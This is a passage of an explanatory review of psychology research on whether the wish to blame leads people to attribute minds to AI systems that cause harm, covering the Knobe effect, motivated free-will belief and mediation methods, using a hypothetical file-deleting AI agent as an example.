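# How the Wish to Blame Affects Whether People See Minds in AI Systems That Cause Harm

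## What are blame and mind attribution, and which could cause the other?

Motivated blame is the hypothesis, from social psychology, that people who want to find someone at fault for a harm adjust their other judgments to support the blame. They come to see more intention, control or mind in whatever caused the harm. Psychologists developed the idea by studying how people judge other people, but it can also be applied to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI system that causes harm is an unusual target for blame because it acts and may seem to plan, but observers disagree about whether it has a mind. If the wish to blame leads people to see a mind in the system, they may scapegoat it by faulting it instead of the people responsible.

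People often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that harm makes people attribute more mind to an AI system, that the wish to blame does so, and that seeing a mind in a system makes people blame it more.

### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose a wholesaler runs an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks on its own. An employee asks it to free up space on a server. The agent mistakes a folder for duplicates and deletes it. The folder held eight years of customer records, and nobody had backed them up.

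The agent caused the loss in the sense that its command removed the files, but the instruction and the missing backup were also causes. None of this settles who is at fault. Blame is a moral judgment that an agent is at fault for something bad. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish it from related responses by its target and by the support it needs. People can get angry at the weather, and they can call an event bad or an action wrong without blaming anyone. Blame is directed at someone in particular, and a person who blames has to be able to give grounds, such as what the accused knew or could have prevented. An employee who complains that the agent should have checked for a backup is blaming it, while one who swears at the screen is only angry. The employee might instead blame the developer, which built the system, the deployer (here the wholesaler), which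 put it into service, or the user who typed the instruction.

Legal liability does not always coincide with cause or blame. A court might order the wholesaler to compensate its customers even if everyone there had behaved well. In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) gives the example of a food-plant manager who took careful safety precautions but whom the law still holds responsible for tainted meat.

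### The two dimensions of mind

Mind attribution is judging that something has mental states or capacities, whether or not it has them. Most research on mind attribution to AI takes its measures from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In that study, visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity or judgment, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. Across 2,399 completed surveys, ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience covers feeling, and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. Agency covers planning, self-control and acting on intentions, and also included memory, communication and thought. Participants rated God high on agency and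 low on experience.

The two dimensions, agency and experience, correlated with different moral judgments. When the researchers asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. The 0.82 correlation is the usual starting point for the idea that seeing a mind in something goes with blaming it. But it is based on 13 characters, and one of the seven capacities in the agency group was "morality", so agency and deserved punishment may be correlated partly by definition.

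*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) notes that some accounts of mind attribution use one dimension or three, rather than two. In its experiments, with 2,702 participants, describing an AI as sentient increased the amount of mind people saw in it, and describing it as autonomous had a smaller effect in the same direction. An experimenter testing how harm or anger affects mind attribution therefore has to keep the description of the system the same throughout.

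Crediting something with a capacity also differs from crediting it with a particular thought. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, treat the capacity as more basic, since people must see a mind before asking what is in it. The employee could think the agent is very good at planning and still believe it deleted the records by mistake. "It can plan" and "it planned this" both count as mind attribution, but a study that measures only one of these judgments does not show whether people made the other.

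### Where AI systems stood in 2025

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison so far. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In it, 975 people in the United States rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. The agency questions were about how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. The experience questions were about physical or emotional pain and pleasure. Two more questions measured what the researchers call moral agency, which covered how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a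 bad outcome.

| Average rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie (robot puppy), 21.9 | Cicero (plays the strategy game Diplomacy), 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba (robot vacuum cleaner), 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |

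Every AI system scored higher on agency than a hard drive and lower than an ant. Several did not differ statistically from a chicken, which had the lowest agency score of any animal on the list. One of these was AgentGPT, the system in the study most like the wholesaler's agent because it breaks a goal into subtasks. ChatGPT scored no differently from a rock on experience.

Participants rated moral agency well above perceived mind. They held the Tesla car about as responsible as a chimpanzee, though less so than a corporation. Cicero ranked first among the AI systems on agency but above only two of the other 13 on moral agency. Across the AI systems, a ten-point increase in agency was associated with an increase of roughly three points in moral agency. Agency and experience together accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency, so perceived mind and responsibility are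 only loosely linked. Ladak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the harm a system could do may explain some of the remaining variation, since a car can kill people and a board-game program cannot.

The study did not involve a harmful incident, so it provides a baseline for what people think before one but no evidence of how an incident changes their views. The moral agency score is also an imprecise measure of blame. Half of it concerns how wrong a harmful act would be, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions cannot fully separate judgments of the system from judgments of its owners and developers, although a supplementary analysis persuaded them that this was unlikely to explain the results.

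### Four causal orders

So mind attribution and blame are at least somewhat correlated. Four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions about what happens after the records vanish.

The most familiar account is that seeing a mind leads to blame. Believing that an AI system could foresee the harm gives an observer a reason to blame it, which someone who thinks of it as just a script lacks. The observer doesn't have to be angry. If this is the right order, the way a company presents its product before an incident matters a good deal, because it can affect whether people see a mind in the product and so whether they blame it.

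Motivated blame reverses this order, so the wish to blame comes before the belief about the agent's mind. The employee is furious and wants a culprit. A script is hard to blame, so the employee comes to believe that the agent knew what it was doing. This belief is sincere, but the employee formed it because it justifies the blame.

A third possibility is that harm alone increases both blame and mind attribution. Gray, Young and Waytz argue that people understand wrongdoing through a template with two roles, an agent who intends and a victim who suffers. When observers see only the victim, they infer an agent. This inference, which the researchers call dyadic completion, requires suffering but no prior wish to blame. Harm could also increase both because it is evidence about the agent. As Malle and colleagues point out, it is reasonable to suspect more carelessness, or worse motives, behind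 a severe harm than behind a slight one.

The last possibility is that nobody's beliefs about the mind have changed. People say "it meant to" because they disapprove, and researchers record the remark as a belief. Someone who ticks "intentionally" for the wholesaler's agent, for example, might still expect a software patch to fix it. Malle and colleagues make this point about how experimenters phrase their questions. People asked who "caused the problem" reasonably take the question to be about fault, and people asked whether someone "knew about" a harmful side effect take it to be about what that person ought to have done.

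Blame and mind attribution could each cause the other. Harm could make people angry, anger could make them overestimate how much the agent foresaw, and that overestimate could then justify more blame.

### Two theories of how people blame

The main theory behind motivated blame is Alicke's culpable control model. It holds that observers judge whether a person chose the behaviour, how far the behaviour produced the outcome, and whether the person wanted or foresaw that outcome. At the same time they react, quickly and with little awareness, to how bad the event is and how much they dislike those involved. A negative reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which observers exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence, or look for facts that support the blame they already favour. Alicke wrote about human wrongdoers, whose minds nobody doubted. The idea that people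 who want to blame a machine will see a mind in it, much as they exaggerate a person's foresight, extends his theory and could be wrong even if the theory is right about people.

Malle and colleagues' path model starts from the same kinds of information, but blame comes at the end. A perceiver notices that something violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it, then whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the amount of blame depends on the agent's reasons. If not, the perceiver asks whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and whether it could have. The model allows for emotion and error, but in it a desire to blame does not routinely come first and distort the other judgments. Also, under the model, people blame only an agent they think can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. An observer who thinks the wholesaler's agent lacks that ability should instead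 consider whether the people around it are to blame.

### Why correlation and mediation cannot choose between them

A correlation between mind ratings and blame ratings fits all four causal orders. Psychologists often try to go further with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one variable on another into a direct part and a part that passes through a third variable. For example, researchers might randomly give participants a version of the deletion story with a small or large loss (H), then collect ratings of the agent's mind (M) and of blame (B). They estimate the effect of H on M (*a*) and the association between M and B with H held constant (*b*). If the product *a* × *b* differs reliably from zero, they report that harm raised blame through perceived mind.

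Random assignment supports a causal reading of *a*, the path from harm (H) to mind attribution (M), but not of *b*, the path from M to blame (B), because the researchers measured M and B without assigning either. Suppose H correlates 0.3 with both M and B, and M correlates 0.5 with B. Then *a* is 0.3, *b* is (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²), or about 0.45, and the indirect effect is about 0.135. If harm instead raises blame and blame raises mind attribution, the indirect effect is the same. Real data rarely give equal indirect effects, but unequal ones would not settle the order either. Both models reproduce the three correlations exactly, and a more reliable questionnaire for one of the ratings could be enough to make one indirect effect larger. A general tendency to give harsh or high ratings could also raise M and B together without either causing the other.

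Methodologists have criticized inferences from mediation tests for years. Fiedler and Harris (2018), in *Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests*, object that researchers treat one significant test as proof that they have found the true mediator, when other causal models could produce the same correlations. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) return to the problem in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* because psychologists still rely on the three-variable mediation model for explanations.

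### What would isolate the wish to blame

The better method is to change only the wish to blame. Every participant reads the same log of the wholesaler's agent, with the same instruction, commands and lost records. The groups differ only in something that makes one of them more eager to blame but has no bearing on what the agent is or did. The researchers then measure how much of a mind each group attributes to the agent.

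Making the loss bigger would not test whether the wish to blame increases mind attribution. It changes the harm itself, so a rise in mind attribution would show only that harm increases it, and participants may also take a bigger loss as evidence of greater carelessness. Making the wrongdoer nastier is nearly as risky. In a well-known experiment in Alicke's *Culpable Causation* (1992), participants more often named a speeding driver as the main cause of a crash when the driver was hurrying to hide cocaine than when the driver was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. But participants might suppose that someone hiding drugs drives more recklessly, in which case the errand was evidence about the driving. Malle and colleagues hold that a stringent test has to rule out every inference of this kind. Angering half the participants beforehand with film of an unrelated crime that goes unpunished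 might meet that standard.

The researchers would also need to check that the manipulation changed the wish to blame, because otherwise a null result would mean little. They cannot use a blame rating for this. Malle and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring the motive to blame by asking how much blame someone deserved, which captures the judgment rather than the wish. The questions about mind need care as well, because people may say "it meant to" only to express disapproval. Participants could voice disapproval first and then choose among several descriptions of the act, or predict what the agent would do if the folder had a different name. The pattern of answers would also help distinguish a wish to blame from an ordinary inference. The wish should raise every judgment that supports blame, including causation, intention and foresight, while an inference from a detail in the story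 should change only the judgments that the detail bears on.

Alicke expects bias to shrink when the evidence is clear, so a fair test of the culpable control model needs a case that leaves some doubt. But Malle and colleagues stress that doubt makes readers search every detail for clues, and then almost nothing an experimenter adds to the story can safely be assumed irrelevant. Manipulations from outside the story, such as the film, are therefore better than changes to the wrongdoer or the damage, though they don't fully solve the problem.

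## Does the wish to blame change what people believe about a wrongdoer's mind?

Most of the evidence for motivated blame comes from studies that used stories about human wrongdoers. Participants had no reason to doubt that these people had minds, so researchers asked narrower questions about whether the wrongdoer caused the harm, meant it, wanted it or acted freely. Participants' answers depend on how bad the act looks. Psychologists disagree about why, because a bad act can make people want to blame someone and can also be evidence about the person who did it.

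### The speeding driver

Alicke's 1992 experiment is an early example. It described a driver, John, who was hurrying home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary present. John's reason for hurrying changed people's judgments about causation and responsibility, but Alicke did not ask them what John had intended or foreseen.

The 174 psychology students read that John was driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. Alicke also gave the accident a second possible cause, which was oil on the road, a stop sign hidden by a branch, or the other driver running a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was" with a single cause. Of the 87 who read that John was hiding the present, 43 named him, compared with 69 of the 87 who read that he was hiding cocaine. Even when the other driver had run a stop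 sign, 17 of 29 students named John if he was hiding cocaine, compared with 8 of 29 if he was hiding the present.

The students' ratings moved much less. On scales from 0 to 10, the average rating for how far John caused the accident was 5.70 with the present and 6.50 with the cocaine, and the averages for responsibility were 6.10 and 6.98. A question that allows only one answer can make a small difference look large, because a student who thinks John and the oil mattered about equally can switch answers after only a small change in opinion. The students also proposed giving the injured driver about $10,000 if that driver had run the stop sign and more than $26,000 otherwise, but Alicke reports no effect of John's errand on these amounts.

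In another of Alicke's studies, 290 students read about Robert, who missed a concert after four mishaps that each delayed him by the same amount. Only one mishap was his fault. The students listed three ways events could have gone differently. When the police stopped Robert for speeding, 57 answers mentioned it. When they stopped him by mistake, between 13 and 34 did, depending on the version. Alicke reads this as the same bias, but a student with no interest in blaming him would still have good reason to mention the speeding, because Robert could have driven more slowly but could not have prevented a police officer's mistake.

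A study with 382 students better shows how much blameworthiness matters compared with the facts. The students read about a man called Starn who poisons his business partner's dinner, either deliberately, to gain control of a business worth over $2 million, or carelessly, by reaching for the wrong jar. Alicke took the students' rating of Starn's act as a cause of the death and subtracted the average rating of three other possible causes. The result was 2.75 for the deliberate poisoning and 1.94 for the careless one. It was 4.98 when the partner would have lived without the poison and −0.95 when the partner would have died anyway, a difference about seven times as large as the one between deliberate and careless poisoning.

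The students learned from the story whether Starn meant to kill, so the study shows at most that beliefs about a wrongdoer's mind affect judgments of causation. To show motivated mind attribution, a study would have to find that the wish to blame changes beliefs about the wrongdoer's mind.

### The chairman and the word "intentionally"

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked about intention directly. In a Manhattan park, 78 people read about a company whose vice-president proposes a new programme that will raise profits. The chairman of the board goes ahead with it for the profit and doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. The story had two versions, which differed only in whether the programme harmed or helped the environment. Of those who read the harmful version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally,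 while only 23 per cent of those who read the helpful version said that he helped it intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders a squad to the top of it. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said the lieutenant put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said the lieutenant did that intentionally.

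This tendency to call foreseen bad side effects intentional more often than foreseen good ones is known as the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. It surprised Knobe because he and Malle had earlier concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about, and neither the chairman nor the lieutenant was trying to produce the side effect. Other researchers have replicated it many times. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early literature, lists replications with different stories, cultures and age groups. *The Dual Process model*, a 2025 study of how people judge side effects while doing another demanding task, still describes it as highly robust.

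Knobe thought that blame might explain the result. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful agent 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The amount of blame or praise correlated at 0.53 with judgments of intention. Part of that correlation comes from the difference between the two stories. If the harm and help groups were the same size, this difference would produce a correlation of about 0.33 even if blame or praise and intention were unrelated within each group. After allowing for this, a partial correlation of roughly 0.3 remains. So people who assigned the chairman more blame were probably more likely to say "intentionally", but the correlation cannot show which judgment came first.

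### Does blame explain the asymmetry?

Cova reviews the many explanations that philosophers and psychologists have proposed in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*. The closest to motivated blame comes from Alicke and the philosopher Nadelhoffer, who give blame the central role. People praise someone for a good result only if that person set out to achieve it, but they blame people for bad results that they merely allowed. The chairman therefore deserves blame in the harmful story and no praise in the helpful one. On their account, this difference affects whether people judge that he acted intentionally.

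Knobe later moved to an explanation that doesn't need blame. He and Pettit argued that people compare the chairman's attitude with the attitude they think a person ought to have. These attitudes fall on a scale from strong reluctance to strong desire, with indifference in the middle. A decent chairman would be reluctant to harm the environment and keen to help it, so an indifferent one is too willing to harm it and not willing enough to help it. On this account, people call a side effect intentional when the agent's desire for it is at or above the expected level. Morality still affects the judgment because it sets that level, but nobody has to be angry or want to punish.

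Neutral side effects provide some support for this account. *Are morally good actions ever free?* (Clark, Shniderman and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research in which participants in the United States and India judged helpful side effects to be less intentional than neutral ones. This fits the account if people expect indifference towards a neutral side effect and enthusiasm for a helpful one. A wish to blame doesn't obviously explain the difference, because neither side effect harms anyone. The philosopher Holton's account, which Cova also discusses, uses norms differently. It holds that a person only has to break a norm knowingly to break it intentionally, but has to be guided by a norm to follow it intentionally. The chairman was not guided by any concern for the environment.

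Perhaps participants don't believe that the chairman is indifferent. Someone who is told that a plan will harm the environment and says "I don't care at all" may come across as wanting the harm, or at least as comfortable with it. Guglielmo and Malle tested this in 2010 with a new version in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment. Participants then gave nearly equal ratings of how much the chairman wanted the side effect, at 3.67 in the joyful version and 3.55 in the harmful one. But 87 per cent called the harm intentional, while only 56 per cent said the same of the help.

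Cova concludes that desire alone cannot explain the asymmetry, and reports that later studies replicated the remaining gap. But that gap was 31 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's original experiment. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but it suggests that much of the original effect came from participants making an ordinary inference about what the chairman wanted.

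Other explanations concern how the chairman sees the side effect. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) proposed that people call a side effect intentional when they think of it as a drawback that the agent accepted to get a benefit. Knobe and Mendlow had already devised a difficult case for theories of this kind. A terrorist is pleased to find out that a bomb is about to kill a nightclub full of Americans, but then learns that his son is inside. He defuses the bomb to save his son, which also saves the Americans. Saving them is a drawback from the terrorist's point of view, yet when Cova put the case to participants, only 23 per cent said that he saved the Americans intentionally.

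Hindriks tried to account for the terrorist case by adding the condition that the agent must see the side effect as a reason against acting and not care. The terrorist does care, so he doesn't meet the condition. Cova ran two further studies and rejected this theory too, but kept its central idea that a judgment of intention should be about the agent's state of mind. If morality affects the judgment in some other way, people are using "intentionally" in a way they would find odd on reflection.

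Knobe's question also allowed only a yes or no answer. Someone who thinks the chairman behaved badly may be unwilling to answer "no, not intentionally", because it sounds like an excuse. The philosophers Adams and Steadman accepted that people answer as Knobe reported, as Knobe acknowledges in a reply to them, but they questioned what such answers reveal about the concept of intention. When Guglielmo and Malle let participants choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did, participants rarely chose one in which the harm was intentional, and they distinguished harming the environment knowingly from harming it intentionally. The chairman did know about the harm, so if most of Knobe's 82 per cent meant only that he knew and went ahead anyway, their beliefs about his mind were accurate and the wish to blame changed only their choice of word.

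### Worse outcomes and larger estimates of damage

If blame inflates judgments about the wrongdoer's mind, a more severe outcome should inflate them further. In *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the agent wanted and believed. Blame and punishment depend much more on the outcome, so people blame and punish an identical reckless act more when it does serious damage. Kneer and Machery (2019) attributed this partly to observers thinking that someone who caused severe harm had been more negligent.

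Kupfer and colleagues call this "backwards inference" because people reason from the outcome to the mind. It supports the claim that harm changes what people believe about a wrongdoer's mind, but the belief is about carelessness. People who decide that someone should have been more careful have normally decided that the person didn't mean to do it, so a rise in perceived negligence isn't a rise in perceived intention. People can also see more negligence without wishing to blame anyone, since, as Malle and colleagues point out, a severe harm can be reasonable grounds for suspecting carelessness.

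Beliefs about intention also affect how large a harm looks. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) found that people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones. In one experiment, whose figures *Scientific American* reported, 55 people read about a man who diverted a river and caused a water shortage. They briefly saw an itemised list of the damage and estimated the total, which was actually $2,862. The average estimate was $2,753 among those who thought he had done it by accident and $5,120 among those who thought he had done it on purpose. Participants overestimated intentional harms even when offered incentives for accuracy, so the overestimates were probably more than a way of expressing disapproval.

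Ames and Fiske attribute the exaggeration to a motive to blame. The result supports the idea that this motive affects how people judge damage, but the study starts from a belief about the man's intention, so it doesn't show that the motive can produce such a belief. Their mediation analysis also has the usual limits. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they raise the same objection as Malle and colleagues, that researchers usually infer the motive from blame ratings instead of measuring it. Ames and Fiske propose borrowing methods from animal research, where experimenters can't ask about motives and have to detect them in behaviour.

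### Does the wish to punish raise belief in free will?

The most direct attempt to link a motive to a belief about the mind concerns free will. Acting freely means more than acting intentionally. Monroe and Ysidron (2019) argue in *Not so Motivated After All?* that when people attribute free will to someone, they mean that the person can choose in line with their desires and overcome constraints. This is close to agency, one of the two dimensions of perceived mind.

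Clark, Luguri and colleagues proposed in *Free to punish* (2014) that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. Most people think it is unfair to punish someone who had no choice, so anyone who wants to punish has a motive to believe that the wrongdoer acted freely, and perhaps that people in general do. The researchers reported support from five studies using experiments, surveys and archival data. In one comparison, according to the *Yale Daily News*, some people read about a corrupt judge and others read about a job search.

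Clark's dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, describes ten studies of the same hypothesis, which vary in how well they isolate the motive. Participants thought that morally bad historical figures had more freedom of choice than good ones, though a tyrant may in fact have had more options than a saint. Belief in free will was stronger in countries with higher crime and homicide rates, but many other differences between countries could explain this. Participants also attributed more free will to other people after thinking about those people's immoral acts, but not to themselves after thinking about their own. A wish to punish could explain this difference, since few people want to punish themselves, but people also know more about the pressures they were under than about the pressures on others.

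Two of the other studies are harder to explain away. In one, thinking about an immoral act increased belief in free will only if the victim was a morally good person. The victim's goodness has little to do with how free the wrongdoer was, though it may change how bad the act seems. In the other, Clark arranged for students to learn of a cheating incident in their own class, which they believed was real. Their belief in free will rose, which Clark attributes to a stronger wish to punish.

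Some questions in these studies asked whether a particular wrongdoer acted freely. Others asked about people in general, often through questionnaires with statements such as "People have complete control over the decisions they make". The general questions are a better test of motivated blame. When a student cheats, an observer can infer something about that student, for example that the student badly wanted a good grade and was willing to break the rules for it. But the incident gives the observer little reason to conclude that human beings have more free will than previously thought. If general belief in free will rises anyway, ordinary inference is a poor explanation and a motive becomes more plausible.

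Monroe and Ysidron tried to replicate both results. In two exact replications and one close one, they found no evidence that reading about immoral behaviour increased people's general belief in free will. That result would have been the harder of the two to explain without a wish to blame. People did attribute more free will to an immoral agent than to a neutral one, both in the close replication and in a new experiment. FORRT's replication atlas, a public record of attempts to repeat published findings, therefore lists the outcome for *Free to punish* as mixed.

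Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2021), in *Motivated Free Will Belief*, replied with 14 new studies, seven of them preregistered, with 4,014 participants in total. They report consistent support for both effects. They also combined the existing data in three meta-analyses, which covered eight kinds of story and eight kinds of free will question. For judgments about a particular wrongdoer, the correlation between reading about wrongdoing and attributing free will was 0.25, from 22 results and 7,619 participants. For general belief it was 0.13, from 27 results and 8,100 participants. When they removed every comparison that might be confounded, for example because the stories differed in more than the wrongdoing, the correlation for general belief was 0.12.

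These effects are modest. With a correlation of 0.25, a randomly chosen participant who read about wrongdoing would, about 64 per cent of the time, give a higher free will rating than a randomly chosen participant who read a neutral story, assuming groups of equal size and normally distributed ratings. With a correlation of 0.13, that falls to about 57 per cent. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no effect. A two-group experiment needs about 460 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13, so a few null results don't show that the effect is zero.

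The pooled evidence therefore favours a small rise in general belief in free will over none. However, it comes mostly from researchers who had proposed the effect, and Clark, Winegard and Shariff themselves call it "not dispositive". They also found that the size of the effect varied with the story and how they measured belief. Some measures are indirect. For instance, Clark found that reading about other people's immoral behaviour made participants think less of research that argued against free will. A participant who wants criminals to go to prison might dislike the practical implications of such research without changing their mind about free will.

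Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, found that people's moral judgments depended on whether they thought the particular agent had a choice, not on their general belief in free will. If so, a stronger belief that humans are free would do little to justify blaming one cheating student. Clark, Shniderman and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2014 study, in which weakening people's belief in free will made them less punitive. Even if Monroe, Brady and Malle are right, the wish to blame could still strengthen belief in free will, because people may adopt a belief that feels like a justification and then not use it. But that would be odd, since a belief about the student would justify the blame better.

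### Any broken norm can make an act look free

Monroe and Ysidron's own explanation, now known as the counternormative alternative, is that people see more free will in any act that departs from what they expect, whether the act is bad, good or merely strange. People usually follow norms, and the pressure to follow them is enough to explain most of what they do. That pressure can't explain why someone breaks a norm, so observers conclude that the person must have wanted to do it strongly enough to overcome the pressure. Acting on a desire despite pressure is a large part of what observers mean by free will.

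When a guest leaves a wedding during the vows, people can infer that the choice was deliberate because everyone else stayed seated. They can infer this without disapproving of the guest. This explanation resembles Knobe and Pettit's account of the chairman, in which people also compare an agent with a standard. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) similarly describe the dispute about norm-breaking agents as one between a desire to punish and an inference about the agent's character.

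In their new experiment, Monroe and Ysidron compared acts that broke norms in different ways. They found that people attributed more free will to agents who behaved badly, but also to those who behaved in good or odd ways, and that inferences about desire best explained the differences. A wish to punish cannot explain the results for good and odd behaviour.

Clark, Shniderman and colleagues had also found that people see good acts as freer than neutral ones, but they explained it by a different motive. They suggest that people want to reward good behaviour, and so have a reason to think that the person deserves credit. In one of their studies, 234 participants recruited online read a passage about research against free will. Depending on the version, a fictional academic concluded that people aren't responsible for their everyday behaviour, that they shouldn't be praised for good behaviour,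 or that they shouldn't be punished for bad behaviour. The researchers expected participants to criticise the research most when it challenged punishment and least when it challenged nothing of moral importance.

The researchers then looked at what predicted the free will judgments. For bad acts, the main predictors were the desire to punish, moral outrage and how serious the crime seemed. For good acts, the predictors included feelings, but also how far the act departed from the norm, how much willpower it took and whether a reward would be useful. On this evidence, departure from the norm explains judgments about good acts better than judgments about bad ones. But the evidence is correlational. Participants who think a crime was freely chosen have more reason to be outraged and to want punishment, so the free will judgment could have caused these reactions.

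A better way to separate the explanations is to compare acts that depart equally from the norm but differ in whether they deserve punishment. Clark, Winegard and Shariff did this in eight of their studies. According to the 2019 preprint of their paper, participants rated the punishable acts as no further from the norm than the control acts, and sometimes as closer to it. The punishable acts still led to more belief in free will, which is hard to explain by norm-breaking alone.

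Comparing equally unusual acts doesn't settle the question, because the counternormative explanation also depends on how much people think the agent wanted to act. Suppose one colleague comes to the office dressed as a pirate and another steals from the coffee fund. People might rate these acts as equally abnormal but still infer that the thief had a stronger desire, because he broke a stronger prohibition and risked dismissal. To rule this out, an experiment would have to match the acts on how much the agent seemed to want to do them and on the pressure against doing them. When Guglielmo and Malle matched desire in the chairman scenarios, the gap in judgments of intention roughly halved. The gap in judgments of free will might shrink in a similar way.

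### Do people revise blame when they learn more?

Alicke's culpable control model and the path model of Malle and colleagues also lead to different predictions about how people respond to new facts. On Alicke's model, people should readily accept facts that make the wrongdoer look worse and discount facts that make the wrongdoer look better. On the path model, a change in any of the judgments that lead to blame should raise or lower the blame.

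Monroe and Malle compared these predictions in six experiments published in 2019. Participants blamed someone for a violation, then received new information about its causes or the person's mental state, and judged again. They changed their judgments in proportion to the strength of the information, and reduced blame about as readily as they increased it, even while doing a distracting task. However, there was an asymmetry when they judged members of another group. Monroe and Malle's explanation is that people are careful about blame because they expect to have to justify it to others, and that this expectation is weaker when the accused is an outsider.

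Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found an asymmetry that goes against motivated blame. When new information put an earlier act in a different light, participants showed a "positivity bias", meaning they were readier to revise towards a favourable view than an unfavourable one. This was partly because the new information led them to attribute the behaviour to something outside the agent. Under the path model this should happen, because a person who learns that the real cause lay elsewhere has lost one of the grounds for blame.

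*Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* shows how much different facts affect people's judgments when they learn them one after another. In the first step, participants judged intentional acts much more severely than unintentional ones (averages of 4.44 and 1.49). In the next step, when they also knew whether harm had occurred and whether the agent had directly caused it, intention still made the largest difference, at 2.46 points. Direct causation added 0.90 points and a harmful outcome added 0.78. In the first step, intention affected judgments of wrongness and blame almost equally, although the researchers had expected it to matter more for wrongness.

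These experiments make it unlikely that blame is usually hard to change. They are weaker evidence on whether the wish to blame affects beliefs about a mind. Alicke expects bias to appear when people are in doubt, and the researchers removed most of that doubt by telling participants what the agent intended before measuring blame. A more direct test would keep the information about the agent ambiguous, let people judge what it intended, and then give them a reason unrelated to the agent to be less angry. If they had inferred the intention because they wanted to blame, they should also become less sure of it.

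### How far each judgment moves

The table compares the main results by giving each as a correlation between the version of the story people read and the judgment they made. The correlations for the driver and the chairman are calculated from the published counts, percentages or test results, assuming equal group sizes where the actual sizes are unknown.

| Judgment | What differed | Result | Correlation |
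|---|---|---|---|
| John was the main cause (Alicke) | Hiding cocaine or a present | 79% and 49% | 0.31 |
| The chairman acted intentionally (Knobe) | Harming or helping the environment | 82% and 23% | 0.59 |
| The chairman acted intentionally, with desire matched (Guglielmo and Malle, from Cova) | Harming or joyfully helping | 87% and 56% | 0.34 |
| This person acted freely (*Motivated Free Will Belief*) | Wrongdoing or a control | Pooled studies | 0.25 |
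| People in general have free will (*Motivated Free Will Belief*) | Wrongdoing or a control | Pooled studies | 0.13 |

The judgments that change most have good explanations that don't involve a wish to blame. People call the chairman's harm intentional far more often than the help, and researchers have replicated this so often that the finding is secure. But inferred desire, expectations about how a decent person would feel and the lack of a better word than "intentional" can together explain much of the difference. People also attribute more free will to a wrongdoer than to someone who does nothing unusual, and this finding is almost as secure, since even the sceptics replicated it. Norm-breaking explains at least part of that difference, though Clark, Winegard and Shariff's results with matched acts suggest that it may not explain all of it.

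A motive to blame would be most useful for explaining changes in general belief in free will, but that effect is the smallest and its replications have had mixed results. A modest effect of motive on beliefs about the mind is therefore possible, but the results of all these experiments can be explained without one. The experiments also concern what a wrongdoer wanted, meant or chose or, in the case of general belief, what human beings can do. None of them gave participants a wrongdoer whose capacity to want, mean or choose anything was in doubt.

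## Do people see a mind behind harm when no person caused it?

Participants in the studies about drivers, chairmen and cheating students knew that a person had done the harm. Other researchers have removed the person, or left it unclear whether there was one, and studied reactions to lost gambles, a mechanical claw, a fatal flood and a stabbed robot. These experiments measure whether people think somebody was behind an event and whether they think a particular thing has a mind, two judgments that are easy to confuse. For example, a gambler can suspect that someone rigged the roulette wheel without thinking that the wheel has a mind.

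### Low offers and lost gambles

Morewedge (2009), in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Rejecting $1 out of $10 therefore costs the responder a dollar, but people often reject such offers, and they do so more often when the offer comes from a person than when it comes from a computer.

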